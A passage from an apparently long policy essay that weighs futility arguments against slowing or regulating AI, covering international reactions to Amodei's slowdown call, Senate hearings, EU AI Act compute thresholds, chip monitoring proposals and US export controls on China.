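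The events of September 2026 offer little hope of a mutual halt. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warning as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026), and Hsiao reports that European governments said halting AI was not an option. But China's response was a poor test of whether it would accept a mutual halt, because the plan it rejected was designed to keep it behind. Stan (2026) points out in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei's essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. The two governments did reach a smaller agreement that autumn on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in November.

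However, Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that leaders in the American industry, at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supported a coordinated slowdown. These companies are each other's closest rivals, so they are the "others" who, according to the futility claim, would carry on regardless. But it is easy to say one would slow down if everybody did, and none of them had stopped.

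Some of their employees want to go further. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and found that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others say the companies should stop training new models entirely. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

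Anthropic's point matters here because a company can withhold one model while training the next, which is not a pause. Two dozen sources are also too few to show how common the doubts are among thousands of employees. Still, companies need these people to build the models and could not simply keep going if enough of them refused.

### Cloning and biological weapons

People sometimes support the substitution claim by saying that nobody has ever held a technology back. Human reproductive cloning is a counterexample. Nobody is known to have cloned a human being, although Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997. Many countries, including Britain in 2001, soon banned cloning people, but the United States never passed a federal ban. A company called Clonaid said in 2002 that it had produced a cloned baby but never offered proof. Researchers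 in Shanghai announced cloned monkeys in 2018, which suggests that biology is not the only obstacle to cloning people.

However, human cloning was easy to give up. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and a doctor with that success rate in humans would cause many miscarriages and perhaps sick children. Few parents want a clone, and cloning has no military use. Amodei's argument relies on the enormous economic and military value of AI, so the cloning case disproves the general rule but does little to weaken his argument.

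Biological weapons are a harder test because armies did want them. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a treaty that banned developing or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

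This is good evidence for the premise that rivals will not stop. The United States gave up a weapon, while the Soviet Union made the same promise in a treaty that provided for no inspections and broke it for two decades. But the United States did not restart its programme even when it came to suspect the Soviets of cheating. It could take that risk because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A country that gave up AI might have no such protection if AI proves as decisive as the people who argue jeopardy expect.

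Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed the Americans were still making the weapons in secret. The Soviet Union might have cheated anyway, but a government has less reason to stop if it is sure its rival never will.

### Inevitability in the Senate

Believing that AI is unstoppable could help make it so in the same way. Amodei calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", though later in the essay he describes the creation of powerful AI as probably inevitable since the invention of the transistor. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) looked for the effects of such beliefs on American senators.

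Leach studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented and grouped passages from the hearings by theme. Industry witnesses, and then senators, repeatedly said that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies building it serve the national interest.

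William Dally of the chip company Nvidia asserted inevitability most plainly, telling the senators that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Leach reads the same assumption into Altman's testimony, while acknowledging that Altman never stated it. Senator Cory Booker said there was no way to put the genie back. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush with no rules and hardly any law enforcement.

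Leach concludes that the belief in inevitability narrowed what senators thought they could do. In her account, it led Blumenthal to assume that laws to slow AI or meaningfully shape it would not pass, although he thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. She also notes that the industry described AI as unstoppable but also so fragile that strict rules would stall it. Both descriptions can be true if the first is about AI worldwide and the second is about American companies, but then strict rules would still slow the companies that had to obey them.

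The study is good evidence that the belief was shared, but weak evidence that it was self-fulfilling. It was self-fulfilling only if the witnesses or someone else persuaded the senators of it, the senators held back for that reason, and a pause would otherwise have been possible. Leach did not test any of these conditions. Booker used the genie metaphor in the first hearing and Dally used it in the third, so Booker cannot have picked it up from Dally's testimony. The senators also heard from people who disagreed. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who had signed the 2023 letter, testified at the hearing where Blumenthal dismissed a pause.

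Blumenthal was predicting that no pause would be adopted, which is different from saying that one would achieve nothing. Part of his evidence was the absence of rules, which he was better placed than most people to change, and he tried. In September 2023, less than two months after the hearing, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a plan that would require developers of the most powerful models to get a licence from an independent regulator. His doubts about a pause evidently did not make him think all regulation was hopeless. They may have kept him from proposing a pause, but confirming that would require interviews with him and his staff.

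## The claim that AI rules are futile because they cannot bind

A licensing plan like Blumenthal and Hawley's also faces a futility argument that does not depend on China. The enforceability claim is that a rule will have no effect because developers can evade it, nobody can check whether they obey it, or it will soon be out of date. Some critics add that developers can obey a rule to the letter without changing anything important.

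### Rules that go out of date

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10^25 is ten trillion trillion. Training takes roughly six operations for each combination of a parameter (a number that training adjusts) and a token (a word or part of a word in the training text). A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about

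6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations

which puts it just over the line.

This kind of rule is called a compute threshold. It appeals to regulators because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, whereas nobody can test how dangerous the model is until it exists. Developers of models above the EU's threshold must evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025).

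The trouble is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the compute needed for some ability is C₀ today and falls by a factor of r every year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / r^t

Suppose training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations now and r is 3. In two years it will take 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, and about five weeks after that it will take fewer than the EU's threshold of 10^25.

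A threefold fall is near the low end of current estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, taken from a 2024 study. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and fifty. At ten times a year, the model in the example would reach the threshold in one year. At two it would take more than three years, and at fifty about seven months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt to AI development. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60 or 16 from the same data, depending on the averaging method.

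These figures are uncertain because developers seldom publish how much compute they used. Some of the apparent progress may also be available only to people with a lot of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern continues, someone with a small hidden cluster of chips would gain much less from better algorithms than the headline rates suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so it is far from certain that the results apply to models near the EU's threshold.

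The EU can change the threshold without rewriting the Act. Article 51, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below it. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one.

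Whether a regulator should raise or lower the threshold depends on which models it wants to cover. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, since developers use more compute every year. A regulator who wants to cover only the most advanced models should therefore raise it, but covering every model with a particular dangerous ability means lowering it, which will bring in more and more small companies and universities. Updating the threshold also can't recall a model that anyone can already download, or account for the extra ability that some models gain from running for longer after training.

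The lawyer Gregory Dickinson makes the best general case against writing rules for a new technology in *Law Proofing the Future*. He argues that lawmakers cannot gather the information they need, that the best-organised companies will shape the rules, and that procedure then makes bad rules hard to replace. He would rather have judges apply old laws on fraud and harm to new cases. But much of this is an argument that rules do damage, not that they are futile. One of his examples is a Mississippi law requiring social media companies to check users' ages, which may have been a bad law but did lead the small network Bluesky to leave the state.

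The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* replies that lawmakers can change a rule as they learn, though it concedes that rules tend to persist after the evidence has changed. Waiting is also risky. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) point out in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that by the time regulators understand a technology, it may be too late to intervene. A threshold that would work for only two years or so is still worth having, and a regulator should have the power and the duty to revise it as it becomes outdated.

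### Rules that developers evade

The AI Act applies to anyone who offers a model in the EU, so a developer cannot escape it by moving abroad. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to inspect models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. A developer could still avoid the Act by withholding models from Europe, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. Withholding a model does little to undermine a rule meant to protect European customers, but it defeats a rule meant to prevent a disaster that could start anywhere.

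Open-weight models are harder to regulate, because anyone who downloads one can run it privately and strip out the safeguards. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Rules are therefore far easier to enforce before release than after. That leaves governments with the training stage, when the developer needs a very large number of chips in one place or in several well-connected places.

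Barnett, who works at MIRI, describes how an international agreement might police the training stage. Governments would ban training above a set amount of compute and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Devices on the chips would check that they weren't being used for banned training. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because a handful of plants make nearly all the advanced ones. Each country would let its rivals verify its compliance.

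Barnett acknowledges the gaps. Smuggled chips have no paper trail, and governments may refuse to open military sites. Developers might learn to spread one training run over many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors watch. If nobody trusts the monitoring devices, countries may have to switch chips off and let inspectors confirm that the chips have no power, which would also prevent ordinary commercial use. The owner of a dangerous model can never prove that every copy is gone. Because algorithms improve, he thinks a restraint lasting more than a few months would need limits on AI research, which would be hard to enforce and would seriously restrict science.

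A recent study by outsiders gives some idea of what inspectors could see. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite pictures to study a data center in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings and estimated the power available for computers from how much heat the units could remove. They combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales and concluded that the site had computing capacity equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

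A site of that size is very hard to hide, even from researchers with no access to it. But the interval is wide enough to hide several clusters of 10,000 chips, and pictures of cooling towers can't show what the chips are computing, so inspectors would need to get inside.

How much these gaps matter depends on the harm. If a rule against biased hiring software binds 90% of employers, it may prevent something like 90% of the bias. With a catastrophic risk, one violator could be enough. Even then partial compliance can help. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

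1 − 0.98^10 = 18%

If a rule makes eight of them safe and two evade it, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98^2, or about 4%. The enforceability claim is much stronger if the evaders are also the most reckless developers or if the number of people able to build such a model keeps growing.

Zhang (2025) argues in *Nirvana AI Governance* that advocates of regulation notice the faults of companies but forget those of governments. A critic who dismisses a rule because some developers will break it makes a similar mistake.

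### Rules that change nothing important

People on opposite sides of the debate call AI rules cosmetic. The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the EU's AI Act demands too much, was disappointed by the 2026 amendments meant to ease the burden on companies. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) made a futility argument against this deregulation, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real" and saying Brussels had only bought itself time.

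Some people who want a halt say much the same about modest regulation. Yudkowsky wrote in Time magazine that he refused to sign the 2023 pause letter because it was "asking for too little to solve" the problem. Barnett warns that if rules allow someone to develop a catastrophically dangerous model, governments may lose the chance to restrain AI later. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view of superintelligence has good reason to think reporting requirements are inadequate.

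However, neither holds that smaller measures achieve nothing. Yudkowsky wrote in the same article that a six-month moratorium would be better than none. Barnett says governments need largely the same monitoring of chips to slow or steer AI as to halt it, so a modest rule that set up such monitoring would make a stricter one easier to adopt. A weak law could also make a stricter one harder to adopt, if politicians then consider the problem solved. This argument from distraction also came up in the dispute over nudges, and here too it needs evidence.

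The clearest case of a developer changing its product in response to a rule comes from privacy law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy. It restored the service about four weeks later, after adding an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training. These changes were real, but they had little to do with catastrophic risk.

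The effect of the AI Act on the most advanced models is harder to judge. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several others signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, promising to assess and reduce severe risks. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own safety policies before the Act came into force in August 2024, so they might have done much of what they now do under it anyway. The Commission gained the power to fine them only four months ago.

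A law can matter even when it requires what companies already do. A company can drop a voluntary policy in a bad quarter, but dropping the same practice is riskier when the law requires it. If so, the AI Act's effect will show up only when a developer wants to cut back its safety work and can't. Amodei's September essay suggests that at least one developer wants such duties. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of what he asked for had already become law in Europe in August 2025.

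Other parts of the Act have had no chance to work. The EU postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems, which include software for sorting job applications, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the duties did not change and that the requirement to tell people when they are dealing with an AI took effect on time. Critics can fairly say that a rule governments keep postponing doesn't bind anyone. But the Trump administration had pressed the EU to loosen its rules, according to The Regulatory Review, and governments rarely do that when they expect a law to have no effect. They may expect only costs, though, since a company can spend heavily on compliance paperwork without making its product any safer.

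### Chip export controls on China

American export controls are a better test, because they have been in force longer and people have tried hard to get round them. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and equipment for making them. It has revised the rules repeatedly since. In 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, then allowed them again. That December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.

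Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei in May 2025 that US chip export controls had failed. He said they had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips, while Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Nvidia loses sales to the controls, so Huang is not a neutral judge, but there is a serious case for his view. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Chinese companies can also legally rent advanced American chips over the internet without any cap, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. China's best open-weight model still trails the American leaders by only about three months.

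DeepSeek has also moved much of its work to Huawei chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. But training a model is harder than running one. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, it could not complete a run even with the help of engineers sent by Huawei, and it went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. They also say that DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs, which suggests that the controls have some effect.

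*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI's full report estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. About 510,000 of its chips, a third of the total, depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled.

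Evasion has therefore helped Huawei considerably but narrowed the gap only slightly. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as Chinese factories could supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output that year. In September, Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad.

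Individual data centres also show the gap. Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger site, probably one of the largest in China, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a margin of error running from about 3% to 12%. Single sites are weak evidence of national totals, since China could spread its chips over more places, but Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

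If export controls had no effect, lifting them would change nothing. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so three million would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's expected output for the year. The strict claim of futility is very hard to reconcile with these estimates.

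Whether the controls succeeded depends on what they were for. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that their real purpose concerns advanced AI, not chips. By that standard, a three-month gap between models is disappointing given a 25-fold gap in chip production. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that a small gap in models would coexist with a large gap in chips. It argued that total computing power would still matter because it determines how widely a country can use AI.

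It is also hard to say how much of the chip gap the controls caused. Chinese chipmakers were years behind before 2022, and American companies have spent far more on data centres. Beijing has discouraged some purchases of Nvidia chips, so part of the shortfall is its own choice. The memory stockpile is better evidence of a direct effect. Chinese companies bought more than ten million stacks before controls on memory took effect in December 2024, and they would have had little reason to if they had expected to keep buying freely.

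Huang's point about Chinese industry may also prove right in the longer run. Epoch AI thinks scarcity gives Chinese developers a reason to improve Huawei's software, which could make its chips more competitive. The controls could therefore have reduced China's computing power in the 2020s and still increase it in the 2030s. But China was trying to build its own chip industry well before 2022, and nobody can observe how fast it would have moved if Nvidia's best chips had remained on sale there.

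The largest unknown for now is how much computing power Chinese customers rent from American cloud providers, which do not publish the figure and may not track it. If the amount is large, the controls have limited the chips Chinese developers can own much more than the computing power they can use.
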